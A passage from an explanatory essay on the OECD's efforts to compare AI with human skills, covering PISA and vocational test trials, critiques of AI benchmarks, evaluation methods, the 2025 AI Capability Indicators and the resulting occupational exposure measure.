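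The same small test gives little support to Davis's warning about difficulty, since GPT-3.5 answered all the questions that are easiest for students and missed only harder ones. But an examiner who knew only its science results would not have expected it to do much worse in mathematics. According to the OECD's *Putting AI to the test* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both beat the average student in reading and science, but on a set of PISA mathematics tasks they scored only 35% and 40%, against 51% for students.

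### From school questions to job tasks

Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman explain why the project also tried vocational examinations. A literacy score is useful mainly because it indicates a broader ability, which it may not do for a machine. Vocational examinations test tasks such as giving a manicure, which is useful to a customer in itself. But success at a manicure shows little about whether a machine could do other jobs.

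Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes how 12 experts rated 13 tasks from German and American exams in July 2022. The tasks came from six occupations, including nursing, metalwork and office management. Most of the experts thought AI could do four of the tasks and could not do five, and there was no majority on the other four. Average confidence ranged from 10% to 92%. The experts rated written knowledge questions for dental assistants well above tasks that need dexterity. Hernández-Orallo was one of the raters and had the lowest average.

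The ratings may have depended partly on the wording. Tasks with short descriptions mostly scored higher than tasks with long ones. The manicure, described briefly, got 35%, and a chemical hair wave, described in detail, got 19%. Tasks with short descriptions may be easier, or the descriptions may leave out what makes a task difficult. One task asked for a computer model of a solid object without saying what the object was, and some experts searched the internet for the missing context. Révai, Staneva and Baret had found a similar fault in Frey and Osborne's one-line task descriptions.

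In September 2022 the experts rated the same tasks again, this time capability by capability. The OECD took the 18 capabilities from the McKinsey Global Institute, which the 2021 volume had criticised for not defining them. The experts found the categories unclear and the human benchmark ambiguous.

By the end of these trials, the OECD had decided to stop relying on expert ratings alone and to combine them with results from tests that researchers run directly on AI systems. Experts would also select and interpret those results and fill any gaps in them.

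### Which objections have lasted?

Several of the 2020 objections concerned the AI systems of that time. Davis's stories about lemonade and blank spaces are about GPT-3, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. A single general-purpose model can now sit a literacy test, a science exam and a law exam, instead of each task needing its own system. This makes human tests more informative than they were in 2020. Having such a model would also have settled much of the experts' argument over numeracy, because they would not have had to imagine the system they were rating.

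The watermelon question is no longer difficult for a chatbot either, but it has been in print since at least 2021, so a correct answer proves little. A new question of the same kind would be a better test. Teaching to the test is a more serious concern now that models train on so much published text.

The problem of invariance remains. GPT-5's full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories, described in the previous section, would be a very strange result for a person. Written professional exams have the same weakness. Staneva and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 scored 83.4% on a neurosurgery exam, against an average of 73.7% for human candidates. The exam can leave out most of a surgeon's job because human candidates learn that part in the operating theatre, but GPT-4 had no such training.

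Researchers have since begun to measure work more directly. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) describes OpenAI's GDPval, in which experts compare what AI and people produce on about 1,300 tasks from 44 occupations. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) uses real freelance projects that clients paid for, and counts how often an AI agent's result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, the same year that GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, reading and writing. Test scores were then a poor guide to whether AI could do a freelancer's job, but we can't tell from the October 2025 result how well the agents of late 2026 would do.

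## Do AI benchmarks fit human skill frameworks, and what did the OECD build instead?

By the end of its trials with expert ratings, the OECD also wanted results from real systems. AI researchers had many, from benchmarks for tasks such as translation, object recognition, theorem proving and poker. But the computer scientists who wrote for the 2021 volume were wary of their field's benchmarks, because programs had often scored well without having the skill a benchmark was named after. The named skills also seldom matched the categories that psychologists and employers use.

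### High scores without the skill

Davis's example in the OECD volume is SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset. Each problem has two sentences, and a program must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man is making music" follows from "A man is playing a guitar on stage", and "A man is asleep" contradicts it. Programs that saw only the second sentence could often pick the right answer, because the people who wrote those sentences had left clues in them. If writers tend to use words such as "nobody" or "asleep" when they need a contradiction, a program can learn to connect those words with that answer without comparing the sentences.

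Hector Levesque tried to rule out such shortcuts with the Winograd Schema Challenge, which he proposed in 2011. It is named after Terry Winograd, an early AI researcher who wrote the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they advocated violence." Here "they" means the demonstrators, but if "advocated" is changed to "feared", "they" means the councilmen. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to know something about councils and demonstrations to tell who "they" are.

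Such sentences are hard to write. Anthony Cohn, of the University of Leeds, gives two that fail because a program can work out what the pronoun refers to without much reasoning. In "The men ate the burgers because they were delicious", the program only needs to know that people are not delicious. If a motorcycle overtakes a push-bike "because it was going so fast", the program can use web searches to find which vehicle people more often call fast.

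At a 2016 contest, no program interpreted ordinary pronouns well enough to reach the round with the schemas. By 2020, the best language models scored around 90% on a standard set of schemas, and reviewers were asking for harder tests. Cohn notes that statistics drawn from large amounts of text had worked far better than the test's designers expected. We can't tell from the score whether the models had picked up some common sense or the schemas had never required it.

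According to Cohn, a good AI competition sets tasks at which the best systems partly succeed. Organisers usually make the tasks harder each year because they expect systems to master the old ones. This helps researchers, but a ministry can't use the scores to track progress, since 60% on this year's harder task may be a better result than 80% on last year's. PISA keeps the same scale, so its results are comparable across years.

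Errors in the answer key also limit what a benchmark can show. Cohn cites a survey of ten datasets that put the error rate at 3.4%. At that rate, a program that was always right would score about 96.6%, and any program that scored higher would be reproducing some of the errors.

Cohn's remedy is to look for what the AI pioneer John McCarthy called elaboration tolerance, which means that a small change to a problem should require only a small change to the system that solves it. In one example, a gardener protects delicate plants by tying them to stakes with string. The tester asks what would happen if the stake merely stood on the ground, if the string went round the plant but not the stake, or if the gardener used a cobweb. Anyone who understands why staking works can answer. Cohn also favours hidden tests, such as a video-game contest in which programs had to play ten games known only to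 the organisers. He also suggests scoring each system on conflicting criteria, so that developers cannot tune it to all of them at once.

### Lessons from robots and translation

Guillaume Avrin drew on more than 950 evaluations that France's national measurement laboratory, the LNE, had carried out since 2008. The LNE tests both components and complete systems. For a weeding robot, a "functionality benchmark" might check whether the camera software can tell weeds from crops, while a "task benchmark" checks whether the robot removes the weeds. A test of the complete robot doesn't show which component caused a failure, and components that work well separately can still work poorly together.

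Avrin sorts the components into five capabilities, which he illustrates with a robot and a falling glass. The robot detects the glass and a person's outstretched arm (recognition), works out that the person is trying to catch the glass (understanding), chooses a path for its own arm (mission management) and moves the arm (generation). If the glass breaks anyway, the robot adjusts its settings (learning).

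Avrin thinks most human tests are too short for machines. A driving examiner needs less than an hour, because a person who copes with typical situations will usually cope with the situations in between. A machine's performance can change abruptly from one situation to the next, so a tester has to try far more situations. He also wants the tester to have no stake in the result and the test data to be new to the system.

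By 2021, AI systems were already becoming harder to divide into components. Avrin acknowledged that developers were increasingly training whole systems at once, which leaves no separate part to test. General-purpose language models are trained this way. A tester can still give one a small, isolated task, such as picking out the names in a text, but success does not prove that the model uses the same process within a larger task.

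Yvette Graham, of Trinity College Dublin, recommends the evaluation methods used in machine translation, where researchers hold a regular contest. The organisers collect new texts from the web that no system has seen. Human assessors then rate the translations from 0 to 100 without knowing which system or person produced them. Systems for European languages improved gradually, by an average of 10% over five years, and a machine has beaten a human translator. Graham warns against reading much into that win because professional translators differ a good deal, so she would include several in any comparison.

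She also shows how a badly chosen formula can rank the wrong system first. Some programs predict how good a translation is, and researchers used to rank these programs by their average error. Suppose three translations deserve scores of 50, 70 and 90. A program that predicts 70 every time is wrong by 20, 0 and 20, an average of about 13. Another predicts 30, 50 and 70, for an average error of 20. The first program ranks higher, even though it gives every translation the same score and the second puts all three in the right order. Graham recommended using the correlation between predicted and actual scores instead, which favours the second program.

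Her most useful suggestion for a labour ministry is to test people working with AI. Researchers would measure how long workers take on a task with and without the system, how much effort goes into preparing its training data and keeping it up to date, and how widely employers could use it. A contest between a person and a machine doesn't measure any of these.

### Categories and scales that do not match

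Even a sound benchmark has to connect with a human ability or a job before it can answer the OECD's question. Avrin tried to match his five capabilities to Hernández-Orallo's 14 human abilities. Part of the result looks like this:

| Human ability | Matching AI capabilities |
|---|---|
| Visual processing | Recognition |
| Memory | Mission management, learning |
| Sensorimotor interaction | Recognition, understanding, mission management, generation |
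| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Understanding, learning |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | Mission management |
| Modelling other minds | Understanding, mission management, generation |
| Metacognition | Mission management |

Few of the matches hold in both directions. For example, a good score for mission management would not show whether a system can reason, judge its own limits or do both. The LNE had also never tested emotion or the modelling of other minds. Avrin suggests that AI may have been too immature or that no client may have asked for such tests.

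The scores themselves can't be combined either. For example, an average of 90% on ImageNet (naming the objects in photographs), 72% on Winogrande (a larger successor to the Winograd schemas) and 570 points in Pacman would be meaningless. Even the two percentages are hardly comparable, since each depends on how hard the questions are. In 2020 the three results would probably also have come from three different systems, so a list of record scores didn't describe any single system that someone could use.

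Tolan and colleagues, who included Hernández-Orallo, partly solved this problem in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (2020). They linked benchmarks to the 14 abilities, and the abilities to tasks in different occupations, which let them make estimates for work that has no benchmark of its own. Because benchmark scores were not comparable, the researchers instead measured how much research each benchmark attracted. Research activity may be high because systems are improving quickly or because they keep failing, and it may be low because a benchmark has been solved. The method can therefore suggest where AI may soon affect work, but it cannot show what AI can do.

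Hernández-Orallo wanted a scale that did not depend on any particular population, human or machine. He attempted one with Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). As in the study by Prunty and colleagues, a language model follows written rules to rate each benchmark question's demands, here on 18 scales of ability and knowledge. A system's ability is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A question's level does not depend on who takes the test, so results from different benchmarks can go on one scale. This is the best answer so far to the Pacman problem, but people still had to define the levels, and the rating model can misapply their rules.

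### Elliott's plan for combining the tests

Before the October 2020 meeting, the OECD team had hoped to find a single taxonomy with a matching set of tests. In the volume's last chapter, Elliott gives up that hope and proposes to combine several kinds of test. He arranges them along two dimensions: whether a test comes from research on people or on AI, and whether it isolates one capability or uses a complex task. This gives him three sources to draw on:

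- human ability frameworks such as CHC, with their existing tests;
- tests of capabilities that AI lacks and that adult tests usually omit, such as common sense;
- real tasks from work, which require many capabilities at once.

Language is an example of why Elliott would want all three. A literacy test allows a comparison with adults, but it may not test common sense that every adult has, which a problem like the gardener's can check. Neither shows whether a system can handle a customer's complaint from beginning to end. The same difficulty had come up with Avrin's robots, and Elliott borrows Avrin's distinction between components and complete tasks.

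Graesser, one of the pilot's raters, suggests keeping track of such a mixture with a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each test question and a column for each ability. Specialists would mark the abilities each question requires. The bottle question from the 2016 pilot would have marks under both vision and counting, showing that it doesn't test numeracy alone. Each profession could then check whether the questions cover what it considers important.

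Graesser expects broad categories to match across fields and finer ones to cause trouble. In reasoning, for example, a theorem prover follows formal logic, whereas people regularly fail to conclude "not X" from "if X, then Y" and "not Y". He would still start with skills that both psychologists and AI researchers have measured, because the tests already exist. That is practical, but it would leave out much of Elliott's second source, the things that either psychologists or AI researchers have neglected.

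Eva Baker and Harold O'Neil concentrate on the raters. They want one group to judge the quality of the tasks and another, made up of AI experts, to judge whether AI could do them. Raters should practise on separate examples and qualify before they start, and the OECD should train more than it needs because some will fail. Some tasks should be repeated without the raters being told, to check whether they give the same score twice. Baker and O'Neil advise against yes-or-no answers, and against letting raters revise their scores after a discussion, since the result may only reflect the opinion of that group.

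They also proposed giving all the AI experts the same set or range of systems to consider. This matters because the optimists and pessimists in the OECD's 2021 numeracy trial were imagining different systems.

### The AI Capability Indicators

In June 2025, the OECD published nine scales, which OECD staff describe in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*. Three concern seeing and acting in the physical world: vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence. The other six cover language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory.

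Many of the volume's contributors worked on the indicators. According to the OECD's technical report (2025), Cohn, Forbus, Graesser, Graham, Hernández-Orallo and Kyllonen helped write them, and Ackerman, Avrin, Baker, Cheke, Davis, O'Neil and Rüschoff reviewed the work or advised on it.

Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has solved, such as retrieving web pages, and Level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. The OECD explains in its chapter on method that the levels are ordered by how difficult they are for AI. This meets Davis's objection that human tests put questions in the wrong order of difficulty for machines. AI's rating on each scale is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably. The evidence may come from benchmarks, competitions or studies of single systems, and experts fill the gaps with their own judgement. The middle levels often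 have standard tests, but many of the upper levels have none.

The OECD finalised the ratings in November 2024, and all nine were Level 2 or 3. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* reports Level 3 for language, for creativity, and for knowledge, learning and memory, and Level 2 for problem solving. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* reports Level 2 for manipulation and robotic intelligence.

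The ratings are based on different kinds of system. Large language models reached Level 3 for language. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games on its own, earned the creativity rating because its solutions were useful and surprising. Older programs that follow explicit rules reached Level 2 for problem solving. Language models reached only Level 1 in that area because they made things up and failed on small variations. The nine ratings show the best performance by any system, and no single system in 2024 matched all nine, which is the problem Hernández-Orallo had warned about.

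Broad scales can hide weaknesses too. Knowledge, learning and memory share a single rating of Level 3, yet when Hendrycks and colleagues later scored GPT-5 on separate abilities, it scored zero on storing new memories. An employer who wants a system that remembers last week's instructions would learn little from the combined rating.

Twenty-five researchers reviewed the indicators in late 2024, and the OECD lists the limitations their review revealed. Some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert. Some capabilities overlap, and the scales do not yet deal properly with groups of AI systems working together. There are decades of benchmarks for language and vision but few formal tests of social interaction and creativity. In response, the OECD published the scales as a beta version, promised to refine them and opened an online collection to which researchers can submit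 tests. In its technical report, the OECD responds to the early feedback and adds a draft scale for consciousness, which the beta version left out.

The beta scales are not yet a "PISA for AI". PISA students sit the same test, whereas the indicators sort existing evidence into levels, much of it from tests designed for other purposes. The OECD planned a 2026 workshop to identify what new tests the scales need, and expected to start developing them in 2027. It also planned a monthly survey of experts to cover what public benchmarks miss.

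The OECD planned the first update to the indicators for early 2026 and left "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, for that edition. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, online by February 2026, still called the indicators a beta version. The OECD's online list of AI papers, which is incomplete, shows no new ratings between February and mid-November 2026. The Level 1 rating for language models on problem solving, at least, is badly out of date.

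### From the indicators to occupations

The OECD has used the scales for the project's original purpose. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) compares AI's capabilities in the nine areas with what each occupation requires and calculates an AI Capability Gap index. As a simplified example, if a job needs Level 4 in social interaction and AI is at Level 2, the gap is two levels. An occupation with a smaller overall gap may be more exposed to change over the next five to ten years, because AI is closer to meeting its requirements.

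The gaps are smallest for routine information processing, administrative work and tasks that people can reduce to rules. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support has the smallest gap. The OECD finds the widest gaps in occupations that depend on judgement in context, understanding other people, complex decisions and responsibility. Some jobs are mainly exposed to language and reasoning systems, and others to robots and machine vision.

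This is a clear improvement on asking researchers whether a whole occupation can be automated, because anyone who doubts a result can look up which capability produced it. But an index built on the November 2024 ratings would understate AI's current ability to do many jobs. A small overall gap can also hide one large gap that rules out automation, so the nine separate comparisons are more useful to an employer than the index. The OECD does not present the measure as a forecast of job losses, which will also depend on regulation, how firms organise work and whether they adopt the technology.
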